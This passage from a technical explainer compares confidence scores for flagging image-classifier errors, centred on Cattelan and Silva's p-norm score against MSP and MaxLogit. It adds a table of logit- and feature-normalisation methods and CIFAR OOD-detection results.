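
Cattelan and Silva tested 84 ImageNet classifiers. They averaged the error rate over all shares of predictions kept, scaled so that 0 is the best possible ordering of predictions and 1 is random. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the MSP got 0.44, plain MaxLogit 0.77 and the p-norm score 0.17. On the older VGG16, the MSP was already good at 0.18, slightly better than the p-norm score at 0.20. Their methods gave a clear gain on 58 of the 84 models.

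Much of the gain doesn't require a norm. Averaged over all the models, the p-norm score improved the measure by 0.069, compared with 0.058 for a temperature tuned for this task and 0.055 for the gap between the top two logits, which needs no tuning. All three reduce the influence of unlikely classes.

LogitNorm inspired Cattelan and Silva's method, but their experiments don't support overconfidence as the reason some models are poor at flagging their own errors. Models with very high MSPs tended to flag their errors well, and those with lower, more even MSPs gained most from the correction. Cattelan and Silva suspect the problem comes from training techniques that soften the labels, such as label smoothing and blending pairs of images.

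Removing the norm helps here because all the images being compared come from known classes. Whether a prediction is right depends mostly on how far one class leads the others, and a large overall scale can hide a narrow lead. For an image from a new class, a small scale may be the main sign that it is unfamiliar, and normalisation can make it look like an ordinary image by removing that sign. The norm can still help predict errors in some networks, as Scott and colleagues found with embeddings trained on cosine similarity.

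The p-norm score also did better than the MSP when known classes changed in appearance. A ResNet-50 classified 80.8% of ImageNet images correctly, but only 58.9% at the second of five levels of image corruption. When it rejected its least confident predictions until accuracy on the rest returned to 80.8%, it could still classify 52.3% of the corrupted images using the MSP and 58.6% using the p-norm score. Cattelan and Silva did not test new classes, so these results don't show that the score would work for OOD detection.

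### The methods side by side

| Method | What it normalises | When | What it scores | Length in the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogitNorm | Logits, by their L2 length | Training | Raw logits, usually by MSP | Yes |
| ELogitNorm | Logits, by mean distance to the decision boundaries | Training, and at test time for calibrated probabilities | Raw logits or features, by many detectors | Yes, with logit scores |
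| T2FNorm | Features, by their L2 length | Training and class prediction | Logits from raw features | Yes |
| Method of Haas and colleagues | Features, by their L2 length | Training | Raw feature norm | Yes, length alone |
| COD | Features and class weights, by their L2 lengths | Training and class prediction | Raw feature norm divided by Mahalanobis distance | Yes |
| Method of Cattelan and Silva | Centred logits, by their p-norm | Test time | Largest normalised logit | No |

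Several of these papers test a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. The AUROC was 91.0% for LogitNorm, 91.1% for ELogitNorm with the MSP and 88.7% for the raw norm after 60 epochs of normalised training. An ordinary ResNet-18 had 87.2% with the MSP and 89.7% with KNN. The training schedules differ, so small gaps mean little, but on this test, switching the ordinary network from the MSP to KNN gave more than half of the improvement that LogitNorm and ELogitNorm did.
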